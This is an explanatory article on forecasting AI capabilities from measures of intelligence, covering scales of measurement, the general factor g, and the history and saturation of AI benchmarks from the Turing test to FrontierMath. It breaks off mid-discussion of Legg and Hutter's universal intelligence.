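# Forecasting AI capabilities from measures of intelligence

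## What must a measure of intelligence do to support a forecast?

To forecast AI capabilities from measures of intelligence, forecasters put a number on how capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, plot that number against time and extend the trend. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The number may be a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), an index that combines many benchmarks, or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

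How good a measure has to be depends on the forecast. Predicting the scores of the next models demands the least. If the best models scored 40%, 50% and 60% on a mathematics benchmark in three successive half-years, a forecaster may guess about 70% for the next one. For the guess to be right, the test has to stay the same and the trend has to continue for another half-year, but nobody has to know what the benchmark measures.

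To support a forecast of when AI will pass some threshold, a measure also needs equal units. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, gives dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. To get such a date from a trend, the forecaster has to place the threshold on the scale, often well beyond any score yet seen, and divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress. This calculation only makes sense if a unit near the threshold represents as much progress as a unit already covered.

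Forecasts about effects in the world, such as how many programmers firms will employ in 2030, usually need all of this and a dependable link from the measure to the outcome. That link must still hold for systems more capable than any people have yet observed at work.

### Order, intervals and ratios

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) proposes sorting scales by how freely one can transform their numbers without losing the information they record. Stevens was responding to a committee that the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed in 1932 to consider whether human sensation could be measured. The committee debated for seven years without reaching agreement, and Stevens thought its members were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement".

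On an ordinal scale, numbers show only order. In Stevens's example, three minerals ranked 1, 2 and 3 by hardness could just as correctly be numbered 1, 5 and 90. An interval scale has units of equal size, which are preserved only if every value is multiplied by one constant and added to another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and the steps are still equal in Fahrenheit (50, 68, 86). But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because both scales have an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, has a true zero. In kelvins, 10 and 20 °C are about 283 and 293, so 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

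Suppose two pupils score 6/10 and 4/10 on a mathematics test. The number of right answers is a ratio scale, so the first pupil has 50% more right answers, but this supports a much weaker claim about their mathematical ability. Adding ten easy questions that both can answer would make the scores 16/20 and 14/20, a lead of 14%. Adding ten hard questions that only the first pupil can answer would instead make them 16/20 and 4/20, a lead of 300%. The first pupil leads in both versions, but the size of the lead depends on the choice of questions, even though neither pupil's ability has changed.

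Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that typical benchmark scores can loosely rank models and record milestones, but cannot support claims that progress is slowing or that AI is halfway to some goal. Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. That gain could reflect a broad improvement in mathematical skill, or a single new technique that solves 60 similar problems. Even this loose ranking can be unreliable, since some models beat others on the hardest problems while solving fewer of the easier ones.

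The half-yearly scores of 40%, 50% and 60% show how the choice of scale affects a forecast. In percentage points they form a straight line, which reaches 90% after three more half-years and 99% after just under four. They also form a straight line when converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which gives −0.41, 0 and 0.41. This second line predicts 69% for the next model, almost the same as the 70% from the first, but it reaches 90% only after about four and a half half-years and 99% after more than ten. Both lines fit the three scores equally well, so the scores give no reason to prefer a date for 99% that is under two years away to one that is over five.

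Part of that difference comes from the ends of the test's scale. Two pupils who both score zero on a calculus test may be a month and ten years away from passing it, but their scores don't show this, which is called a floor effect. A ceiling effect is the same problem at the top of the scale. If a model scores 97%, its successor can gain at most three points, however much better it is, so a curve that flattens near 100% is no evidence that progress has slowed. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracks this problem using the standard deviation of scores among models from the same period. As the best models approach the ceiling, this spread shrinks towards zero and the benchmark stops showing which model is better. AI researchers call this saturation.

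Forecasters can still do arithmetic on ordinal scores. Statisticians have long disputed Stevens's classification as a guide to practice. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results". A trend line on a doubtful scale may still predict well, but the scale gives no reason to expect the line to stay straight, so trust in it has to rest on how well it has predicted in the past.

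### From the score to what people care about

If a benchmark had even units, two steps would still separate its score from anything a forecaster wants to know. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes these as the step from the score to the thing scored, and the step from the thing scored to what people care about. Both steps are short in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is roughly half as fast as a professional who takes 10. In football, a stopwatch measures a player's running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things equal, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Loose positive correlations are enough to make it likely that the ordering of scores carries across both steps, but the distances between them carry across only if the links are close to laws.

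Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that users and policymakers care whether an AI system can do mathematics, but care little about its score on a particular mathematics benchmark. Its mathematical ability determines whether it can file taxes or price insurance.

Psychologists distinguish between a test's reliability, construct validity and predictive validity. Reliability is how consistent the scores are, such as whether the same test-taker would get about the same score on another day or on another sample of similar questions. Classical test theory writes a score as X = T + E, a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. A test can be reliable without construct validity. For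 example, grading essays by their weight would give consistent scores that don't measure the quality of the writing. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts some other outcome that matters.

A variable can predict performance without measuring ability. A pupil's home address, for example, may predict exam results fairly well. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) adopt a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause, rather than merely correlate with, differences in scores. They compare this with a mercury thermometer, whose reading people trust because they understand how heat makes mercury expand.

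Predictive validity, meaning that scores on a measure correlate with the outcome being forecast, is often enough for near-term forecasts. A long-range forecast, however, uses the measure outside the range in which anyone has checked that correlation. If the score and the outcome rose together only because a third factor raised both, a change in how developers build their systems could raise one without raising the other.

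### What a century of human testing produced

Human intelligence testing began with a complaint that experimental psychologists had carefully measured reaction times and skin sensitivity but had hardly shown that the results bore on life outside the laboratory. The English psychologist Charles Spearman made this complaint in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He proposed to test for a connection using correlation, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores have a perfect positive linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation.

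At one preparatory school he had the pupils' standing in four subjects and tested how finely they could tell musical tones apart. The subjects all correlated with one another. Among the pupils who took music lessons, pitch discrimination also correlated with classics (0.66), French (0.65), English (0.54) and mathematics (0.45). Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold, meaning that every test in a set correlates positively with every other.

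Spearman knew that unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are, so he corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. He checked the correction on data from a man and a woman who each shot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives about 1.0, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands. When he applied the correction to the schoolchildren's results, he claimed that the different intelligences had a single function in common, and that it coincided completely with what the senses had in common.

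That was too strong, but later psychologists kept the common element, which they call the general factor, or g. It is a single latent ability that accounts for most of the shared variation in a set of tests. Psychologists cannot observe it, so they infer it from the pattern of scores. According to Krakauer's review, a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of all the variation in a battery of tests, and narrower abilities and error account for the rest. The factor is still stable, since batteries that different psychologists built independently, out of apparently different tests, yield general factors that correlate above 0.95.

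In the classical procedure for computing an intelligence quotient, or IQ, the tester adds up a person's right answers, finds that person's rank among people of the same age, and reads off the matching point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A person who outscores 84% of the group gets 115, and one who outscores about 98% gets 130. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because the scores are read from this curve, but the procedure doesn't test whether they are equal amounts of intelligence. Stevens classified intelligence scales as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. In a later table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, he listed standard scores of this type under interval scales with a question mark.

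IQ still predicts a good deal. Krakauer describes g as a strong predictor of job performance, educational attainment and health, and *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) adds that more specific abilities improve long-run forecasts of social outcomes. These predictions compare people with their contemporaries, so a measure that ranks people well is mostly enough. An AI forecaster wants to know how fast the whole field is progressing, and human testing has been much less successful at measuring rates of change. Lewis points to vertical scaling, in which educational testers link tests for different ages to track children's growth. Depending on the method, the same children's growth can seem to speed up or slow down as they go through school.

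### Is g a cause or a summary?

Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that Spearman thought g was something real in the mind, a kind of "mental energy". The correlations between tests do not establish that alone. Arthur Jensen, one of g's best-known defenders, called a large general factor "merely a consequence" of the positive correlations among all cognitive tests, though he offered this as proof that g exists at the level of factor analysis (Jensen, 1984). Krakauer separates psychometric g, the statistical regularity that hardly anyone disputes, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain it.

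Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, showed how it could arise without any single capacity. Suppose the mind contains a very large number N of small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random share of them. If one test uses a share p and another a share q, they have about Npq bonds in common, and the expected correlation is

Npq / √(Np × Nq) = √(pq).

Tests that use 64%, 36% and 25% of the bonds will then correlate at 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. A single general factor that correlated with the three tests at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would produce the same three correlations. Thomson concluded that g was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

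Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, sides with Spearman. He argues that if any bond can help with any test, then the bonds are general intelligence cut into pieces, and the share of them that a test uses is the same quantity as the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for (the square of the test's correlation with g). Thomson also never explained how a mind would select the right number of bonds for a task. These are fair objections to sampling as a theory of the brain, but they do less to weaken Thomson's more modest point that two different causal stories fit the same correlations.

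Another explanation, mutualism, is that abilities begin largely separate and help one another grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. After some years the abilities correlate. On this view, g summarises how the whole system has developed but doesn't cause that development, much as a share index summarises a market without moving its prices.

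Whether g is a cause or a summary matters for extrapolation. If g is a cause, raising it should raise performance on untested tasks. If it is a summary, the correlations reflect how the tested minds came about, and minds with a different history might show a different pattern. AI systems have a very different history, and whether they have a general factor of their own is a separate empirical question.

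The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection, which Lewis applies to AI. Michell argues that psychometricians assume the traits they study are quantities, with amounts that add up as lengths do, and build this assumption into their statistical models. But whether a trait has that structure is an empirical question, and the levels of a trait could have a clear order without adding up in this way. Fitting a model that outputs evenly spaced numbers does not settle the question, because the model would space them evenly in either case.

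*Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter on fifty years of work, rejects the conclusion that sound psychological measurement is impossible. Theorists in this tradition worked out conditions that orderings must satisfy before an attribute can be treated as a quantity, and researchers can check some of these conditions against data. An AI benchmark might one day pass such checks. Even then, as Lewis notes, its equal units would measure success at answering the benchmark's questions, and we still wouldn't know how far that success is from being good at mathematics.

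## Why have the tests for AI kept changing?

AI researchers have replaced their tests every few years, usually because machines had mastered the old ones, whereas psychologists have used much the same kinds of intelligence test for about a century. Many of the AI tests were introduced by people who expected that no machine could do well at one chosen task without being intelligent more generally. They gave reasons and often forecasts, so we can check whether they were right.

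### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In what later became the standard version of the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and has to pick out the person.

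Turing chose conversation because questions can cover almost any field of human endeavour. His examples included a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He treated success as strong evidence of thinking, but accepted that a machine might think and still lose the game, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He saw no need to worry about this if a machine could play the game well.

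Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not the pass mark for the game.

The year 2000 passed without such a machine. In 2014 the organisers of a London contest claimed success for Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of its 30 judges. The persona's age and nationality excused the chatbot's gaps in knowledge and English, and many AI researchers dismissed the claim.

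The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen provided much better evidence in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), whose results they first released in 2025. They ran 1,023 five-minute games in which undergraduates and paid online participants questioned a human and an AI system side by side. In some games, the model was told little more than to convince the interrogator that it was human. In others, a longer prompt told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the longer prompt, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. With the shorter prompt, the figures were 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama 3.1.

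Turing's forecast required a machine to win only 30% of games. Both models did so overall, even with the short prompt, though they fell just short among the undergraduates, at 28% and 26%. On this evidence, his forecast came true about 25 years late.

By contrast, only one participant mistook the language model for the human in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025), which set no time limit. Temtsin suspects that models passed earlier tests because the games were short. Jones and Bergen tested this by running 396 fifteen-minute games, in which the newer GPT-5 won 59% and Llama 56%. Time pressure therefore seems unlikely to explain their result, although an interrogator with unlimited time might still do better. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that models had previously passed only in English, with American participants and an elaborate prompt, but reports that a model has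 also passed in Finnish.

What the game measures matters more for forecasting. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. A model therefore has to hide much of what it can do. Turing may have foreseen this, since the witness in his sample dialogue takes 30 seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness rather than testing intelligence directly.

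This makes the win rate a poor measure of capability. With the short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o won 21% of games, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that could only turn people's remarks back into questions, won 23%. The two scored about the same even though GPT-4o could write working computer programs.

### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible continuations for a machine to examine them all, so they expected a good program to need something like a human player's judgement about which moves to consider. In the same year Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

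It took almost forty years for a machine to beat the world chess champion. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½. It used special-purpose chips to examine up to about 200 million positions per second, and scored them with a formula that engineers and chess masters had tuned by hand. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that no machine could search everything, but Deep Blue searched so much more than a person that it could win with much cruder judgement.

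Deep Blue's victory was little evidence of how well AI could do other tasks, because almost nothing in Deep Blue applied to them. Its formula for judging positions gave weight to factors such as the king's safety, which have no meaning outside chess. Even the general method of searching ahead did not work well in the board game Go, where a player typically has around 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and it is much harder to tell who is winning. Strong amateurs could still beat the best Go programs in 1997. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat one of the world's best players, and it relied on neural networks that had learned to judge positions.

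The trend in the playing strength of chess programs would have been quite a good basis for forecasting when a computer would beat the champion, but almost useless for forecasting when one would translate a novel or recognise a dog.

### Pictures and sentences

In 2009, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. They thought that vision research was short of data, and that a system would have to learn a good deal about how the visual world looks to recognise objects, such as dogs, in ordinary photographs. In the yearly contest that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had five guesses for each photograph. The best program was right 72% of the time in 2010 and 74% in 2011. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet scored 85%, and by 2015 the best score was 96%, slightly above that of a person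 who had trained for the task. In 2017, the contest's last year, 29 of the 38 teams scored above 95%.

Work on ImageNet contributed more to other areas of AI than work on chess did. AlexNet's success persuaded researchers to train large neural networks on many other problems, including speech and translation, and networks trained on ImageNet were good starting points for other vision tasks. But a program that scored 96% could still only label pictures. The 2012 jump in scores was evidence that neural networks were a general method, though an individual system's score did not measure its intelligence.

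Researchers tried to avoid relying on a single task to test language understanding. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), released in 2018, combined nine tasks, and its 2019 successor, SuperGLUE, combined eight. *Beyond rating scales* says the tasks included judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting paraphrases, answering questions and common-sense reasoning. The idea was that only a model with a general understanding of language could do well on the whole set. The best models passed GLUE's human baseline within about 14 months and SuperGLUE's within 20 months. By September 2022, according to *Beyond rating scales*, 20 models had surpassed human performance.

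These humans were not experts, and the models had sometimes found shortcuts. In one GLUE task, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that models often answered yes just because the two sentences shared the same words. For example, they accepted that "the doctor paid the actor" follows from "the doctor was paid by the actor". On test sentences where this shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy fell sharply.

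### Exams for language models

By 2020, language models could attempt questions on almost any subject without special training, so researchers began to give them exams. In September 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from primary-school mathematics to law and medicine. They wanted to measure how much models had learned from reading text, and to cover so many subjects that a model with narrow skills could not do well. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44%, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4 reached 86% in March 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90% that December.

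In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model solved 6.9%. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Extending the trend in model size, the team warned that it would be impractical to get strong results just by making models larger, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. Google's Minerva reached 50% 15 months later, a faster rise than most forecasters had expected. Minerva was much larger than the earlier models, but it had also trained on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning, and gave the most common answer from many attempts. A specialised version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90% in May 2024, again with many attempts per problem.

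David Rein and colleagues created GPQA (2023) to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They needed questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts could answer but other clever people could not, even with a search engine. Experts in the relevant field scored 65%, skilled people from outside it scored 34% after spending more than half an hour per question, and GPT-4 scored 39%. Two years later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, the subset that developers usually report.

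In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, which they intended to be the final academic exam of its type. Hundreds of specialists contributed questions from the edge of their fields, and the finished test has 2,500 of them. The best early score on the text-only questions was 13.4%. The test's creators thought models might plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In July of that year, xAI reported 50.7% on the text-only questions for a version of Grok 4 that used tools and ran several copies in parallel. By September 2026, scores had reached 61.4%.

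The research organisation Epoch AI created an even harder test, FrontierMath. After seeing some of the hardest problems in the original set in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected them to resist AI "for several years at least". In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of fifty research-level problems that were harder still, and the best model solved about 5%, or two or three of them. In June 2026, after finding faults in many of the problems, Epoch AI corrected Tier 4 and cut it to 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

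### How long does a benchmark last?

A simple way to compare lifetimes is to count the months from a benchmark's launch until some system scored 90%.

| Benchmark | Launch | First best score | 90% reached by | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest | 2010 | 72% | 2014 | about 48 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70% | October 2019 | 18 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5% | January 2021 | 20 |
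| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | December 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | May 2024 | 38 |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 39% | November 2025 | 24 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 13.4% (text only) | not reached (61.4% in September 2026) | at least 20 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | September 2026 | 14 |

Eight famous benchmarks are too few to confirm the common claim that benchmarks are wearing out faster over time. FrontierMath Tier 4 fits the claim, since it lasted the shortest time of the eight despite its low starting score. But GLUE and SuperGLUE wore out about twice as fast as the later MMLU and MATH. How long a benchmark lasts also depends heavily on how hard its makers chose to make it.

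*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined sixty text-based benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as saturated only when the best scores cluster near the highest that seem attainable. A benchmark on which models match human performance may not be saturated, because it may still distinguish between models that all beat people. The paper calls it stagnation when the best scores cluster well below the ceiling. A new kind of model may end stagnation, so a forecaster who reads it as a limit on AI could badly underestimate later progress.

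Their saturation index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance alone might produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference, then

index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

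The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on how the index treats the number of questions in a benchmark. A few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, so Akhtar and colleagues calculated SE using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop size from dominating the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the two models score 92% and 88%. Treating the test as if it had 20 questions gives an index of about 0.84, which counts as highly saturated. Using all 400 gives about 0.03, which counts as low. When the team used the full number of questions on their data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking from most to least saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

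Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models. The share was 55% among those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant, although age did have a consistent effect once the team accounted for other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into the formula, because more questions give a smaller standard error.

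Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions secret delayed saturation, but only four of their sixty benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than crowdsourced tests of the same age. One example they gave was the puzzle test ARC-AGI, although AI systems have since scored 98% on its first version.

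### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described a paradox, now called the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. A popular version, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter credited to Larry Tesler, defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". If the tests changed for this reason, critics have been dismissing real evidence of machine intelligence. On the rival view, each success showed that a machine could do the task without general ability, so the critics were right to look for other tests.

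One way to judge whether a change of test was justified is to check what people predicted beforehand. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter said he used to think that chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He changed his test after his prediction about how a machine would have to win at chess had failed. Keeping chess as a test of general intelligence would have meant ignoring that result.

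Philosophers had raised their main objections to the Turing test long before any machine passed it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that looked up its replies in a stored list of every sensible conversation of a given length. He argued that it would pass the test with the intelligence of a toaster. People who say today that passing proves little are often repeating an old argument. Still, Jones and Bergen suggest that people may have come to see social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate, because computers now excel at logic and arithmetic. This is close to the AI effect, but it is also a sensible view for an interrogator trying to tell a person from a machine.

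Another way to decide is to look at what else the winning systems could do, and so far this gives the critics the better case. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the programs that won on ImageNet could do little else without further training. The models that beat people on GLUE sometimes failed at the skill they seemed to have shown.

The exams since 2020 are harder for critics to dismiss. The same GPT-4 that scored 86% on MMLU's 57 subjects could also write software, translate and summarise documents, and nobody had built it for any one of these jobs. A machine might pass any one exam by some narrow trick, but that explanation becomes less plausible as one model passes more of them. Critics can still object that these exams resemble one another. Nearly all use short, self-contained questions with answers that are easy to check. A model could be good at all such questions and still be poor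 at running a project for a month, and more exams of the same kind would not reveal that weakness.

### What a new test does to a trend

When researchers replace a test, scores on the new one can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU and 39% on GPQA. OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond and 13.4% on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. A chart that always showed the best score on the newest exam would climb, drop and climb again, even though no model had become worse. Its average level over the years would depend more on how hard test makers tried to make their exams than on the abilities of AI.

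To join two series of test scores, a forecaster needs models that have taken both tests and scored somewhere in the middle on each. Such models are often scarce, because researchers tend to introduce a new test when the best models are already near the maximum score on the old one. If those models score 97% and 98% on the old test and 2% and 3% on the new one, a few lucky answers could account for the one-point gaps, so the forecaster can't tell how many points on one test correspond to a point on the other. Older models that would have scored in the middle on the old test usually score near zero on the new one. Zhu (2026) argues in *One Capability or Many?* that because scores reach the top of each test, release date is a major factor in any comparison of capabilities made while the best models keep improving.

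The makers of new tests also lower the starting scores by screening out questions that current models can answer. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors put each question to several leading models, and the organisers generally rejected those that the models could answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the makers remove the 300 or so that it happens to get right. It has scored zero on the remaining 700, but if it tried them again it would get about 210 right. A new model of the same ability would also score about 30%, which would look like a large advance. The real effect is smaller, because questions differ in difficulty and screening with several models leaves fewer questions that a model missed only by chance. But it still inflates the earliest part of the trend, which is all that a forecaster has when a test is new.

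The choice of difficulty can also make progress look sudden. If almost all the questions on a test are about equally hard, a model can go from failing most of them to passing most of them after a modest gain in ability. MMLU mixes primary-school questions with professional ones, so its scores rose over several years. Tier 4 contains only research-level problems, and its scores rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. AI became much better at such problems, but the steep rise doesn't prove that it was improving faster than during MMLU's 39 months.

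## Can a test measure a machine's intelligence rather than its skill?

Deep Blue was very good at chess but had no way of learning anything else. A forecaster would rather measure a system's ability to learn new skills, because that should help predict how well it will do on tasks nobody has tested yet. Researchers have tried giving machines human IQ tests, defining intelligence mathematically, measuring how efficiently systems learn, and checking systems against a list of human abilities.

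### IQ tests for machines

In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called ANALOGY to solve a type of puzzle common in intelligence tests: figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of five other figures? ANALOGY broke each figure into parts and recorded how the parts related, such as a triangle inside a square. It then looked for rules that would turn A into B, loosened them until they also turned C into one of the answers, and chose the answer that needed the least loosening. Evans estimated that it did about as well as a high-school pupil on these puzzles, but it could do nothing else.

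In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe of Monash University showed that a small program could score near the human average on IQ tests. It had about 960 lines of code, with separate routines for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. Its scores on twelve tests averaged 96, compared with the human average of 100, but ranged from 59 to 112.5.

Neural networks learn to solve such puzzles from examples, so nobody has to write the routines. In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind generated puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people find the pattern in a grid of figures and pick the missing one. They trained a network on 1.2 million of these puzzles. On new puzzles of the same kind, it chose the right answer out of eight 63% of the time. When the new puzzles used values outside the range it had trained on, such as larger shapes,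 it was right 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A person who had grasped a rule like "the shapes grow from left to right" would have little trouble applying it to larger shapes.

Today's language models can attempt IQ tests without any such special training. The website Tracking AI gives them an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it, which would put a person in the top 1%. On a similar test that the site's owner keeps offline, o3 scored 116. Contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data) may explain the gap, or the offline test may be harder.

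Even a clean score of 116 would be hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the test works the same way for machines as for people. Psychologists call the property they need here measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

A French vocabulary test can't fairly compare the intelligence of French and Japanese children, because a Japanese child will score lower than an equally able French child. Asking for a list of digits to be repeated backwards has the opposite problem with computers, because it overestimates their intelligence. People who do well at this task tend to reason better, but even a very simple computer can reverse a list of thousands of digits.

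*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that top language models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices when shown the puzzles as images. When given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Their reasoning ability is presumably the same in both cases, so at least one of the scores partly measures something else. Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gap to the models' poor visual perception.

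In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to prove their claims by giving their systems IQ tests. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in a 2012 paper, *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*. They argued that a human IQ test can be short because its designers can assume that nearly everyone who takes it can follow instructions, recognise everyday objects and learn from a mistake. The designers therefore include only tasks on which people differ. Those tasks predict a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to occur together, but a machine may do the tasks and have none of the abilities that the designers assumed.

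*Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?* (Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid, 2015) discusses Detterman's answer to programs like Sanghi and Dowe's. In the full version of his challenge, experts would assemble a set of tests for machines, and only programs not specialised for those tests could enter. This would rule out hand-written tricks. But the experts would have to decide which tests to include, and if a machine passed, they might be tempted to look for tasks that people can do but the machine cannot. The resulting test, like the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, could separate people from machines without measuring intelligence.

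An IQ also depends on a norm, because it only compares a person with others of the same age. Legg and Hutter point out in a paper discussed below that a norm for machines would keep shifting as technology improved, and that some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others.

I think Detterman's rule deals with the charge of cheating, and language models come much closer to satisfying it than ANALOGY did. But the rule can't supply the evidence that makes a human IQ score useful. We know that IQ predicts job performance because psychologists followed people into their jobs. We can't use those studies to predict what a language model with an IQ of 116 will be able to do.

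Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues wanted to replace IQ tests with universal psychometrics, their term for measuring cognitive abilities in any animal, human or machine. An IQ question counts as hard if few people get it right, but a universal test would base difficulty on the task itself, for instance on the length of the shortest program that solves it. The test would use rewards instead of instructions, as experiments with animals do. In 2011 the group tried an early version on 20 people and on Q-learning, a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. The people and the program scored about the same. The group took this as a sign that something was wrong with the test, since Q-learning is clearly less intelligent than a person.

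### Universal intelligence

The mathematics behind such tests comes largely from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). After collecting informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then formalized each part of that definition.

An agent, in their sense, is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment is anything that receives the actions and sends back the next observation and reward. Chess against a particular opponent is an environment, and so is a game of guessing coin tosses. The rewards in any one environment can add up to at most 1, so no environment counts for more just because it pays more. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

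Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight of the environment.

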